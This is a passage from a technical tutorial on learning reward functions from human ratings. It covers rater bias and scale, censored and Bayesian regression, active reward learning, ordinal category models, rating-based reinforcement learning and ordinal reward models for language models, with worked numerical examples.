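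Reliability can also depend on what people are judging. HelpSteer2 is a public collection of language-model answers that people rated on several attributes. *Poolwise* (2026) reports the reliability of a single annotator against the others as 0.62 for helpfulness, 0.63 for correctness and only 0.26 for coherence. Reliability compares noise with the real variation between answers, so the coherence figure could be low because the scores are noisier in absolute terms or because nearly all the answers were coherent.

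Repeated scores of the same trajectory give a direct estimate of $\sigma_i$, which is otherwise hard to estimate. Without them, a model that fits both the score and the noise may assign high noise to trajectories whose scores it predicts badly, and training then stops improving those predictions. Estimating $\sigma_i$ from comparisons is harder still, because doubling every reward and every standard deviation leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) fits a mean and a standard deviation to annotators' votes on pairs. In simulations with five votes per pair, adding two reference signals, or anchors, made both estimates more accurate.

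### A bias and a scale for each rater

The previous section's intercept corrects for a single rater whose zero is in the wrong place. With several raters, one shared intercept can make the estimates worse. Suppose a strict rater scores A and B accurately, at 6 and −1, and a lenient rater, who adds 4 to everything, gives C a 2. Least squares gives 2 for road and −1.4 for mud without an intercept, and 3.33 and −0.33 with a shared one. The robot takes P in both cases, because the extra points on path C make mud look harmless.

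The remedy is to give each rater $j$ an offset $b_j$ and, if needed, a scale $a_j$:

$$v_{ij} = b_j + a_j\, w \cdot \psi(\tau_i) + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Three scores cannot determine two weights and two offsets. But if the lenient rater also scores A, at 10, the four scores give offsets of 0 and 4 and the true weights of 2 and −3. It is therefore worth having raters score some of the same trajectories. When scales vary too, the user must fix one of them, since doubling every $a_j$ and halving $w$ leaves the predicted scores unchanged.

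Agreement statistics can easily miss these differences. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) notes that essay raters whose marks correlate equally well with a standard can still differ in severity. For ordered categories, *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a model that gives each rater a severity parameter on the same scale as item quality.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates an offset and a scale for each of 1,394 people in PRISM, a dataset in which participants from 75 countries scored language-model answers from 0 to 100. Most of them gave too few scores for a reliable line of their own. Raj therefore moves each person's estimate towards the population average, keeping a share

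$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

of the individual estimate, where $\tau^2$ is the variance between people and $V_j$ is the sampling error of person $j$'s estimate. To take invented numbers, if offsets vary between people with a standard deviation of 10 points and single scores have a standard deviation of 20, then five scores give $V_j = 80$ and $\omega_j = 0.56$. Fifty scores give 0.93.

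The typical error in predicting a person's held-out scores was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each person, and 23.3 with the shrunken lines, an improvement of 8.6% over the common line. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, and adjusting only the scales reduced it by 0.7%. So most of the gain came from knowing how generous each person is, and Raj finds that this part of the gain appears even after shuffling the rewards. The shrunken lines beat the common line from about five scores per person and did worse at around three. They made predictions worse for about 28% of people.

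These gains in predicting scores do not necessarily mean that the reward is better. Raj applies the correction after training the reward model, and a line with a positive slope cannot change which of two answers ranks higher, so accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without it. By contrast, the offsets in the lenient-rater example improve the reward because the regression fits them together with the weights.

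An offset also removes only a bias that is the same for every trajectory. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if some condition of the rater consistently leads them to favour answers with certain wording, the reward model will tend to learn to reward that wording. More data of the same kind would not remove this bias.

### Scores at the ends of the scale

A rating scale has a top and a bottom, so a rater can't score a trajectory below the minimum, however bad it is. Suppose the field's rater uses a scale that starts at 0. The scores of A, B and C become 6, 0 and 0, and least squares fits them perfectly with weights of 2 for road and −2 for mud. Under these weights P and Q tie. Because the fit is perfect, nothing in it shows that B and C deserved scores below 0.

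Censored regression handles this by treating a score at the end of the scale as a bound. Let the scale run from $L$ to $U$, and suppose the rater forms a judgement $G(\tau) + \varepsilon$ with Gaussian noise, then reports the nearest value on the scale. A score strictly inside the scale contributes the usual Gaussian density to the likelihood. A score at either end contributes the probability of a judgement at or beyond it:

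$$P(v = L) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{L - G(\tau)}{\sigma}\right), \qquad P(v = U) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{G(\tau) - U}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. Lennon uses the same kind of term for yes-or-no answers and notes that its logarithm is concave, so for a given $\sigma$ a standard optimiser won't get stuck at a false maximum.

In the field, path A's score now suggests that road is worth 2, while the scores for B and C show only that road and mud together are worth 0 or less. The likelihood keeps rising as the value of mud falls, so the maximum likelihood estimate for mud is minus infinity. This is awkward but less misleading than −2. Either a prior or a more informative path would make the estimate finite. For example, a path with three road steps and one mud step has a return of 3, well inside the scale, so its score would put mud at −3.

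### A posterior over rewards

A Bayesian treatment keeps every set of weights and records how probable each one is. Take a Gaussian prior on the weights with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_p$, and Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The posterior is then also Gaussian:

$$w \mid M, v \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}A^{-1}M^\top v,\; A^{-1}\right), \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}M^\top M + \Sigma_p^{-1}.$$

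For a path with feature totals $\psi$, the predicted return has mean $\psi \cdot \hat{w}$ and variance $\psi^\top A^{-1}\psi$, where $\hat w$ is the posterior mean.

With only B and C scored, the data determine just the sum of the two weights, and the smallest weights that fit the scores exactly are both −0.5. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 3 and the noise is set to 1, the posterior mean is almost the same, at −0.49 for both weights. The posterior also shows that the scores leave the difference between the weights undetermined, since its standard deviation is still the prior value of 4.24, while that of the sum has fallen to 0.44.

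| Path | True return | Predicted return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −1.48 | 6.40 |
| B | −1 | −0.99 | 0.44 |
| C | −2 | −1.98 | 0.89 |
| P | 1 | −1.48 | 2.22 |
| Q | 2 | −0.49 | 2.13 |

The prediction for A is badly wrong, but its standard deviation of 6.40 shows that it is close to a guess. The returns of P and Q are also uncertain, but the choice between them depends only on the sum of the weights. That sum has about a 99% probability of being negative, so the robot can already choose Q with some confidence.

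After A is scored 6, the posterior is 1.94 ± 0.33 for road and −2.88 ± 0.55 for mud. These error bars are reliable only if the rater model is right. If the rater instead scores each path by its worst step, the estimate for road is 0.63, again ± 0.33, which is about four standard deviations from the truth. With $\sigma$ fixed, the formula for the covariance doesn't contain the scores, so the error bars are the same whatever the scores are.

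Collecting more scores reduces ignorance about the reward but not noise in the labels, so it helps to separate the two. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tries to detect both in reward models trained on comparisons. It reverses some of the training preferences to test the response to noise, and uses unfamiliar kinds of input to test the response to ignorance.

The formula applies to language models if the reward is a linear function of the model's internal representation of a prompt and answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe reward models in this form and say that the representation has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Determining every weight from the data would therefore require at least 4,096 scores. With fewer, the prior determines whatever the data leave open.

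### Choosing what to score next

Since the covariance doesn't depend on the scores, the user can calculate how much a new score would help before asking for it. Boyd and Vandenberghe call this experiment design. One of their criteria, D-optimality, minimises the volume of the region in which the weights probably lie. For a single extra score with equal noise, this means picking the trajectory whose return is most uncertain, which is path A in the field example.

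The best trajectory to score can depend on the goal. If the robot only ever has to choose between P and Q, only the sum of the weights matters. Scoring A is the most informative choice for learning the reward, but it barely helps with this decision. It leaves the standard deviation of the sum at 0.44, while scoring C again cuts it to 0.33.

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) let a robot choose its questions while it was learning. They preferred scores to comparisons because a comparison conveys only one bit, whereas a review of experiments had found that people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits when judging stimuli that vary along one dimension. Their model summarises a trajectory by a short list of features $o$, such as the forces at the fingertips, and uses a Gaussian process to predict the score of the whole trajectory from $o$, without dividing the score among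 the steps.

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, under which similar inputs have similar values. The similarity of two outcomes here is $k(o,o') = \theta_0^2 \exp(-\|o-o'\|^2/2\theta_1^2)$. Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between the rated outcomes, with the noise variance $\beta$ added along its diagonal, and let $k_o$ be the vector of similarities between a new outcome $o$ and the rated ones. The prediction has mean and variance

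$$\mu(o) = k_o^\top K^{-1} v, \qquad \sigma^2(o) = k(o,o) - k_o^\top K^{-1} k_o.$$

Far from any rated outcome, the mean returns to zero and the variance to its prior value. (Replacing $k$ with $\psi^\top \Sigma_p \psi'$ gives Bayesian linear regression again.)

After each batch of attempts, the robot updates its policy using the predicted scores. It then picks the most promising of its past attempts, using a rule such as the probability of beating the best so far. It asks the expert for a score only if nobody has rated that attempt and $\sigma(o)/\sqrt{\beta}$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, meaning the uncertainty is large compared with the rater's noise. The search repeats until no attempt qualifies.

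Daniel and colleagues first simulated a five-link arm reaching for a target. Raising $\lambda$ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of questions and moderately reduced performance. They also compared ratings with imperfect demonstrations on a task of passing through set points, where the best possible reward was about 1,000. With one point to pass, ratings did better throughout. With two points, five demonstrations did better than five ratings (994 to 971), but ten ratings did slightly better than ten demonstrations.

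A real five-fingered robot hand then learned to grasp a heavy cardboard box without seeing it. In each of three trials it made 150 attempts, and an expert scored some of them between −1000 and 1000. It learned a good grasp in all three, using 6, 12 and 27 ratings. In the third trial a thumb joint failed after about 80 attempts. The old grasp stopped working, so the robot tried others whose forces were unfamiliar, and the number of rating requests jumped. With a handwritten reward for total force, the hand learned to lift the box but not to keep it upright. Using only the ratings from the first trial, it also learned to grasp a wooden pestle.

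Learning a working grasp from six ratings is remarkable, though the setting was favourable, with a handful of well-chosen features and an expert who knew the method. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) state in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* that they served as the human experts themselves.

The 2015 paper also addresses the difference between learning the reward and learning what to do. Under its selection rule, the robot computes the policy update that would follow from each possible score for an attempt, and requests a rating only if the update would differ enough from the one it would make without a rating. On a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright, this rule required fewer than half as many ratings as the earlier rule and gave slightly better results. Learning the task on a real pendulum took about eight ratings on average.

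### Why the robot cannot simply order the ideal trajectory

Daniel and colleagues choose only among attempts already made, because the robot doesn't know how to produce an arbitrary outcome on request. Burchfiel and colleagues prove that this can be hard even when the environment is fully known, because finding a policy whose expected feature totals equal a given target is strongly NP-hard. No efficient algorithm exists for such problems unless P = NP, even when all the numbers are small.

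The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a decision problem for an agent. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_4$", and asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. The environment has one feature per variable, and each run goes as follows:

1. Chance picks one of the clauses.
2. The agent picks one of the three terms in that clause. This adds −1 to the variable's feature if the term is plain, and +1 if it contains "not".
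3. The agent moves to a state belonging to that variable, where it picks +1 or −1 for the same feature, and the run ends.

The target is an expected total of zero for every feature. Suppose the agent always makes the same choice in the same state. If it chooses +1 at $x_1$'s state, the totals can be zero only if every clause that leads there does so through $x_1$ rather than its negation, which amounts to setting $x_1$ to true. Choosing −1 likewise sets $x_1$ to false. A policy that meets the target therefore gives a consistent assignment with a true term in every clause, and any such assignment gives a policy that meets the target.

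The argument requires the agent's choices to be deterministic, but Burchfiel and colleagues define policies to allow random choices. If two clauses lead to $x_1$'s state through plain $x_1$ and one through "not $x_1$", picking +1 there with probability 2/3 makes the expected total zero. A suitable probability always exists, whether or not the puzzle has a solution. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006), in *Markov decision processes with multiple objectives*, had already found this difference between random and deterministic strategies for discounted rewards. Checking whether any strategy achieves a given list of values takes polynomial time, but the problem is NP-complete if the strategy must be deterministic and memoryless. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) show that two objectives are enough to make the deterministic problem NP-complete, and give an integer-programming method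 for it.

Random policies only partly solve the problem for someone collecting scores, because the rater sees individual trajectories, whose totals can be far from the policy's average. However, the abstract of Burchfiel and colleagues' paper describes the result as the hardness of producing maximally informative trajectories, while the theorem is about hitting an exact target, and a useful trajectory rarely has to be that exact. With B and C scored, the uncertain direction is road minus mud. A planner can search along it by treating road as worth +1 and mud as −1, which is an ordinary planning problem whose solution among the five paths is A.

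## Models of rating categories

A rating scale puts trajectories in order, but its steps may not be equally large. Suppose the rater in the field gives 5, 4 and 1 stars to paths A, B and C, whose returns are 6, −1 and −2. A drop of 7 in return lowers the rating by one star, and a further drop of 1 lowers it by three. Least squares fits all three ratings exactly with an intercept of 7 and weights of −0.67 for road and −2.33 for mud. A perfect fit can therefore produce a reward with the wrong sign, as it does here for road. Because these weights penalise every step, the robot prefers Q, which has a single road step, to A, the best path in the field.

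Another rating reveals the misfit but does not correct it. If the rater also gives 4 stars to Q, whose return is 2, least squares can no longer fit every rating exactly, and its best fit is 0.03 for road and −1.63 for mud. The road reward now has the right sign, but the mud penalty is about 50 times as large, when the true ratio is 1.5.

Psychologists face the same problem with questionnaires. In a tutorial, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) warn that treating ordered categories as numbers can distort effect sizes, produce false alarms and even reverse the difference between two groups. Averaging several items doesn't remove the problem. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, add that an analyst who treats the categories as numbers has no sure way to detect these errors. They recommend a model that estimates the spacing of the categories.

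### Learning where the categories begin and end

The usual model of this kind is the cumulative model. The rater forms a judgement $G(\tau) + \varepsilon$, as before, and reports the category whose interval contains it. With $K$ categories there are $K-1$ thresholds $\zeta_1 < \dots < \zeta_{K-1}$ between them, and

$$P(y \le k \mid \tau) = F\big(\zeta_k - G(\tau)\big),$$

$$P(y = k \mid \tau) = F\big(\zeta_k - G(\tau)\big) - F\big(\zeta_{k-1} - G(\tau)\big),$$

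where $\zeta_0 = -\infty$, $\zeta_K = \infty$ and $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the noise. A logistic $F$ gives the ordered logit model, which El Asri and colleagues used in 2016 to predict their users' ratings, and a Gaussian $F$ gives ordered probit. Censored regression treats a score at either end of the scale as a bound. The cumulative model does this for every category, and it learns the bounds along with the reward.

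In the field, the true weights are compatible with thresholds of −1.5 between one star and four and 2.5 between four stars and five. The rater never used two or three stars, so the thresholds between one star and four coincide at −1.5. Intervals of different widths now account for the uneven spacing of the stars, so the weights no longer have to.

The ratings do not determine the origin or scale of the returns. Adding the same constant to every return and every threshold changes no probability, which is why Bürkner and Vuorre leave the intercept out of the model. Doubling the returns, the thresholds and the noise also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they fix the standard deviation of the noise at 1, and the weights are then in units of the rater's noise. Neither choice affects how the robot ranks its paths, though the earlier warning about trajectories of a single length still applies.

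When ratings contain no noise, the reward and thresholds can grow without limit during fitting. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that if some reward and thresholds put every training example inside its interval, multiplying both by any number above 1 improves the fit. The paper prevents this growth by penalising the squared size of the thresholds.

With only A, B and C rated, any weights that put A above B and B above C can fit the ratings arbitrarily well. These include both the true weights and the least-squares answer of −0.67 and −2.33, so under the ordinal model the least-squares answer is still possible but is no longer the single best fit. Adding the rating of Q rules it out. A has five stars and Q has four, which means three road steps are worth more than one, so road must have a positive value.

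The cumulative model relies on the rater's inconsistency to measure how far apart two returns are. With the thresholds above and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, repeated ratings would give B one star 31% of the time and C one star 69% of the time. Under the Gaussian curve, these shares place B half a standard deviation above the threshold and C half a standard deviation below it, which gives the correct gap of 1. Path A would get five stars 99.98% of the time, and a return of 60 would get much the same ratings as a return of 6. Because the rater almost never confuses A with C, only paths with returns between theirs can show how far apart they are.

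This makes the estimated distances depend on the assumed noise. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, illustrate this problem with surveys in which people report their happiness in categories such as "very happy" or "not too happy". They show that, unless two groups have exactly equal variances, a lognormal transformation of the hidden scale can reverse an ordered-probit finding about which group is happier on average. A robot that has to compare gambles by their average return faces a similar difficulty.

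However, returns are sums over steps, so a reward learner can sometimes use these sums to replace the missing distances, which happiness researchers cannot do. In the earlier coin-toss example, the robot should take the track rather than Q only if two road steps and one mud step are together worth more than nothing. Suppose the rater gives five stars to a path with three road steps and one mud step, whose return is 3. This path adds exactly those steps to Q, which has four stars, so the order of the two ratings is enough to decide whether to take the gamble. A language model has only one step per trajectory, and if the reward is a flexible network, no such sums are available to replace the missing distances.

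### Rating-based reinforcement learning

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, brought rating categories to deep reinforcement learning. A person watches a short clip of a simulated robot and puts it in one of $n$ classes, from 0 (the worst) to $n-1$. With $\hat{R}(\sigma)$ for the return that a neural-network reward gives clip $\sigma$, the method rescales these returns so that they run from 0 to 1 over the rated clips:

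$$\tilde{R}(\sigma) = \frac{\hat{R}(\sigma) - \min \hat{R}}{\max \hat{R} - \min \hat{R}}.$$

The class boundaries $0 = \bar{R}_0 \le \bar{R}_1 \le \dots \le \bar{R}_n = 1$ come from counting. If the rater called 40 clips out of 100 "bad", the first boundary lies halfway between the 40th and 41st lowest predicted returns. The probability of class $i$ is then

$$Q_\sigma(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad z_i = k\big(\tilde{R}(\sigma) - \bar{R}_i\big)\big(\bar{R}_{i+1} - \tilde{R}(\sigma)\big),$$

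where $k$ expresses how consistent the rater is. Training minimises the cross-entropy, $-\log Q_\sigma(c)$ for a clip that the rater put in class $c$.

Take three classes with boundaries at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, $k = 10$, and a return of 0.5. The exponent $z_i$ for the middle class is $10 \times \tfrac16 \times \tfrac16 = 0.28$, and for each outer class it is −0.83. Exponentiating gives 1.32, 0.43 and 0.43, so the middle class has a probability of 0.60. The same calculation at higher returns gives:

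| Normalised return | Bad | Middling | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Completing the square makes the formula easier to read. If class $i$ has midpoint $m_i$ and width $w_i$, its exponent equals

$$-k\big(\tilde{R} - m_i\big)^2 + \tfrac{k}{4} w_i^2.$$

So a class is likely if the return lies near its midpoint, with a bonus for wide classes. The $\tilde{R}^2$ term is the same in every class and cancels, and the odds between neighbouring classes simplify to

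$$\log\frac{Q(i+1)}{Q(i)} = k\big(\bar{R}_{i+2} - \bar{R}_i\big)\big(\tilde{R} - \bar{R}_{i+1}\big).$$

This is a form of what Bürkner and Vuorre call an adjacent-category model, in which a separate logistic curve describes the choice between each pair of neighbouring categories. They find it hard to think of a natural process that would lead to it, and recommend it mainly for mathematical convenience.

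### Where the loss moves the returns

White and colleagues state that the probability of a class peaks when the return is at the class midpoint. The last two rows of the table contradict this for the top class, whose midpoint is 0.83. The derivative explains why:

$$\frac{\partial \log Q(c)}{\partial \tilde{R}} = 2k\Big(m_c - \sum_j Q(j)\, m_j\Big).$$

Training moves a clip's return until the average midpoint, weighted by the predicted probabilities, equals the midpoint of the class the rater chose. For a middle class, this happens at or near the class's midpoint, so the loss pulls the returns of clips in that class together there. The top class has the highest midpoint, which no weighted average can exceed, so the derivative is always positive and the loss pushes "good" clips towards 1. By the same argument, it pushes "bad" clips towards 0.

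With little data, these forces bring back the evenly spaced scale that the method was supposed to avoid. Suppose A, B and C are the only rated paths and each is in a different class. Normalisation fixes A at 1 and C at 0, and for $k = 10$ the loss is lowest when B is at 0.5, although B's true normalised return is 0.125. A reward function gives B a value of 0.5 only if it assigns zero reward to road. Least squares with an intercept gives the same answer when fitted to stars renumbered 3, 2 and 1. More clips per class would help, since each clip would constrain the same step rewards in a different way.

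White and colleagues tested the method on people who had never seen the simulated robots before. Of the 20 participants, 7 worked with a running cheetah, 7 with a swimmer and 6 with a one-legged hopper that had to learn a backflip. Everyone spent 30 minutes rating clips of one to two seconds and another 30 minutes choosing between pairs of clips, in random order. They made about 14 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 comparisons. Policies trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. One cheetah run with ratings ended with a reward below −10, while most runs ended above 20. Participants found rating less demanding and less discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally.

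The study used only two classes, "good" and "bad", so the formula for the odds reduces to $k(\tilde{R} - \bar{R}_1)$. This is ordinary logistic regression with one threshold, and it can't test how well the model handles the middle of a scale. In other tests, which used simulated ratings, more classes improved the performance of a simulated walker but reduced that of a four-legged robot. One of the researchers also rated cheetah clips with 2 to 8 classes, with three runs for each number of classes, and 3 to 7 classes worked better than 2 or 8. White and colleagues suggest that with too many classes a rater can no longer attach a clear meaning to each one.

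Early in training, nearly every clip is bad, and this imbalance makes the method unstable. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini model to rate the clips. They found that some training batches contained clips from only one class, which made the boundaries between classes unreliable, and that the network learned to predict the most common rating for every clip. To address both problems, they drew every batch from all the classes and gave rare classes more weight.

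Luu and colleagues also replaced the cross-entropy with the absolute error $\sum_i |\mu(i) - Q(i)|$, where $\mu(i)$ is 1 for the class $c$ that the rater chose and 0 otherwise. This equals $2(1 - Q(c))$, so a single wrong label can add at most 2 to the loss, while cross-entropy has no upper limit. However, if the same clip sometimes gets one rating and sometimes another, the absolute error is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the more frequent rating, whereas cross-entropy is lowest when the network matches the frequencies, which carry the information about distance.

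### Adding a numerical target

Cross-entropy doesn't depend on how far the wrong guesses are from the chosen class, except through the shape of $Q$. Wu, White and colleagues wanted a rating of 3 to count as closer to 4 than to 1, which is why they combined classification with squared error. Their full loss is

$$L = \frac{L_{\text{class}}}{2\lambda_1^2} + \log\lambda_1 + \frac{L_{\text{reg}}}{2\lambda_2^2} + \log\lambda_2.$$

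The parameters $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the learned balance between the two parts. At the optimum, each $\lambda^2$ equals the corresponding loss, and substituting this back leaves $\tfrac12\log L_{\text{class}} + \tfrac12\log L_{\text{reg}}$ plus a constant. In effect, the method minimises the product of the two losses, so halving either one lowers the objective by the same amount, whatever its units. Wu and colleagues describe the weights as the model's confidence in each component, but the weights measure only how closely the network fits the numerical targets, not whether those targets are right.

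The targets are the weak point. A clip with rating $y$ gets the target $\log(1 + \alpha\sum_t y)$, where the sum adds the rating once per step and $\alpha = 0.5$. For a clip of 50 steps, ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 3.26, 3.93 and 4.33, so the gap between the lowest two classes is nearly five times the next gap. Wu and colleagues chose this compression to keep training stable while most ratings are low, and with a suitable number of classes their agents beat agents trained on the simulator's own reward. But for the rater in the field, the largest gap in return lies between the top two ratings, so a logarithm would make the distortion worse.

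### Ranks as targets

The ranking method of Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor needs neither boundaries nor numerical targets. They call it Ranked Return Regression for RL, or R4. For a draw of one trajectory from each of the $n$ classes, its loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\text{rank}(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i)\big)^2,$$

where $c(\tau_i)$ is the class and the ranks run from 0 to $n-1$. If the classes are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is 2/3. True ranks jump from one whole number to the next and give gradient descent nothing to follow, so R4 uses soft ranks, which vary smoothly with the returns. In one of Kharyal and colleagues' examples, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have true ranks of 1, 0 and 2 and soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

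R4 has features of both families. It minimises a squared distance and has no probability distribution for the rater's response, but like an ordinal model it uses only the order of the categories. The exact-rank loss is zero once the order is right, so it does not draw trajectories in the same class together.

Kharyal and colleagues prove a theorem about which rewards reach zero loss. They assume that:

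- the rater sorts trajectories into ranges of true return without any mistakes
- the network can represent the true reward
- the soft ranks equal the true ranks.

Then the rewards with zero loss are exactly those that give a higher return to every trajectory in a higher class. If a reward orders the classes correctly, the ranks in any draw match the class numbers. Conversely, any two trajectories from different classes appear together in some draw, and zero loss in that draw means they are in the right order. For a slightly relaxed notion of solution, the result still holds if each soft rank is wrong by less than $(\sqrt{2n}-2)/(n-2)$, which is 0.39 for five classes.

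Kharyal and colleagues call this solution set complete, because it never leaves out the true reward, and minimal, because no method could shrink it without further assumptions. The set can still be large. Given only A, B and C, it contains both the true weights and the weights −0.67 and −2.33 from the start of this section, and the theorem does not establish which of them training will find. The argument of Afsharrad and colleagues implies that the cumulative model also gets arbitrarily close to a perfect fit for exactly the same rewards, if nothing penalises their size. R4's advantage is that it reaches a perfect fit with finite rewards.

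Kharyal and colleagues also argue that the true reward need not minimise White and colleagues' loss. Their proof places the lowest loss at a class's midpoint or its edges, which doesn't match the derivative above. The conclusion still holds, because clips that share a class but differ in true return can't all have returns where the loss for that class is lowest. But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that ratings are faultless. A rater who really chose classes with probabilities $Q$ would sometimes put a clip near a boundary in one class and sometimes in the other. These ratings would pull the predicted return in opposite directions, and with the right boundaries the pulls would cancel on average at the true return.

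Real ratings contain mistakes. To account for them, Kharyal and colleagues split the expected squared error into the squared gap between the rank and the trajectory's average rating, and the variance of the rating, which the reward can't affect. R4 therefore fits its ranks to the average ratings, and it should find the right order as long as better trajectories get higher ratings on average. This argument doesn't consider that the algorithm includes one trajectory from each class in every draw. If a class has a single member, that trajectory is in every draw, so a mistake in its rating has far more influence than a mistake in a crowded class.

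In simulation, R4 did better than White and colleagues' loss on the same data. Kharyal and colleagues first trained rewards on fixed, balanced sets of trajectories from three control tasks, with ratings computed from the true returns. On every task, agents trained on R4's rewards learned faster or ended with higher returns. The researchers then collected simulated ratings during training on six other tasks, and also tested three methods that learn from comparisons. R4 learned significantly faster than every other method on three of the six tasks and reached higher final returns on four. Its performance also stayed stable as the number of classes changed, while the performance of White and colleagues' method declined. The simulated ratings were noise-free, as the theorem requires.

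Kharyal and colleagues also recruited eight people, who watched clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a hopping robot, or both. Participants chose how many classes to use and could add a lower one if they saw a worse clip. They ended up with between 4 and 12 classes, some containing a single clip. The researchers trained separate rewards for each participant, using 100 ratings per task. The average final return on the reaching task was −27.7 for R4 and −44.6 for the older method. On the hopping task, it was 1,410 for R4 and 724 for the older method. Both differences are large compared with the variation between participants, and R4 trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than R4 trained on simulated ones.

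People often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns under the simulator's reward. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that human feedback captures preferences the simulator's reward lacks. The differences could equally come from raters being inconsistent, and there is no way to tell without repeated ratings of the same clip. The instructions may also have contributed, because they asked participants to favour slow, controlled movements of the arm.

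### Ordinal rewards for language models

Afsharrad and colleagues apply learned thresholds to judgements in which an annotator says, on a seven-level scale, which of two answers is better and by how much. The thresholds divide the difference between the two answers' rewards, rather than a single return, into levels. Earlier methods set the spacing between levels by hand. Llama 2's developers, for instance, tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four strengths of preference.

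The learned thresholds did better overall, but not in every case. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. The best version of their method, which treats "A is much better" and "B is much better" as mirror images, had a higher average than all three hand-tuned methods in 7 of the 12 cases. It was much better at predicting the strength of a preference. On held-out data it came within one level 72.5% of the time, compared with at most 48.7% when they fitted thresholds to rewards that the older methods had already learned. It therefore seems worth learning the spacing of the scale together with the reward, rather than correcting for it afterwards. Even when they shifted every training label by one level, average accuracy on one of the benchmarks stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, against 0.84 with clean labels, as one would expect if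 the thresholds adjust to a consistent distortion.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps the absolute scale but gives each answer a probability distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. The distribution comes from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the nine digits as its next word. The training data are mostly plain comparisons, and training maximises the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred answer exceeds one drawn for the other:

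$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_c(s) \sum_{s'<s} p_r(s').$$

An answer wins only if its rating is higher than the other's. If both rating distributions are uniform, each answer wins with probability 4/9 and they tie with probability 1/9, although the training data contains no ties. Training therefore pushes preferred and rejected answers towards opposite ends of the scale. Comparisons alone don't give a rating of 7 a fixed meaning, so a second stage adds the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" and shifts probability towards ratings of 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively.

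For a good answer paired with a bad one, a simple version of that second stage maximises the probability that the good answer is rated 7–9 and the bad one 1–3. Training stalls because moving the good answer from 7 to 9 gains nothing. Region flooding fixes this by extending the rewarded combinations of ratings, so that a higher rating for the good answer improves the objective again.

After the second stage, the average gap between a 32-billion-parameter reward model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 10.6% to 5.2% on RewardBench, a standard test set. The effect on ranking answers was less clear. Accuracy on tasks with checkable answers rose by 1.1 to 2.1 points across four model sizes, but the average over four benchmarks changed by −0.3 to +0.7. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* attributes the uneven results to rough quality labels, which an AI system assigned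 and people only lightly corrected.

The learning algorithm receives the average rating, $\sum_s s\,p(s)$, as its reward. This treats the nine digits as evenly spaced numbers. An answer certain to get a 5 and one equally likely to get a 1 or a 9 receive the same reward, whether or not a rater would consider them equally good.

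## Turning scores into comparisons

Ordinal models discard the distances between rating categories. Pairwise comparisons discard the categories too, keeping only which of two trajectories scored higher. The usual reason for doing this is that people read the same scale differently. *Dialog Control via Preference-learning based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami, 2012) describes two raters who think equally well of a conversation, but the strict one gives it a 3 and the lenient one a 6. No single reward can reproduce both scores, but the two raters should still put other conversations in the same order.

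### Learning from the order of the ratings

Sugiyama and colleagues had 1,260 conversations in which one person listened attentively to another. Two annotators who had not taken part rated each conversation on a seven-point scale, according to whether they would have felt listened to in the speaker's place. Every sentence had one of 32 labels, such as greeting or question. The speaker's labels served as states and the listener's as actions, and the algorithm had to find a reward for each move from one speaker label to the next. It repeats four steps:

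1. Use the current rewards to compute a value for every listener action, looking two steps ahead.
2. Add up these values along each conversation to get a predicted rating.
3. Find the pairs of conversations that the predicted ratings put in the wrong order.
4. For each of these pairs, adjust the rewards to raise the prediction for the better conversation and lower it for the worse one.

The goal is to put as many pairs as possible in the right order. Sugiyama and colleagues used only pairs whose ratings were at least two points apart, because an annotator might easily rate a closer pair in the opposite order. The predicted rating isn't quite a return, because it adds up values that already include future rewards.

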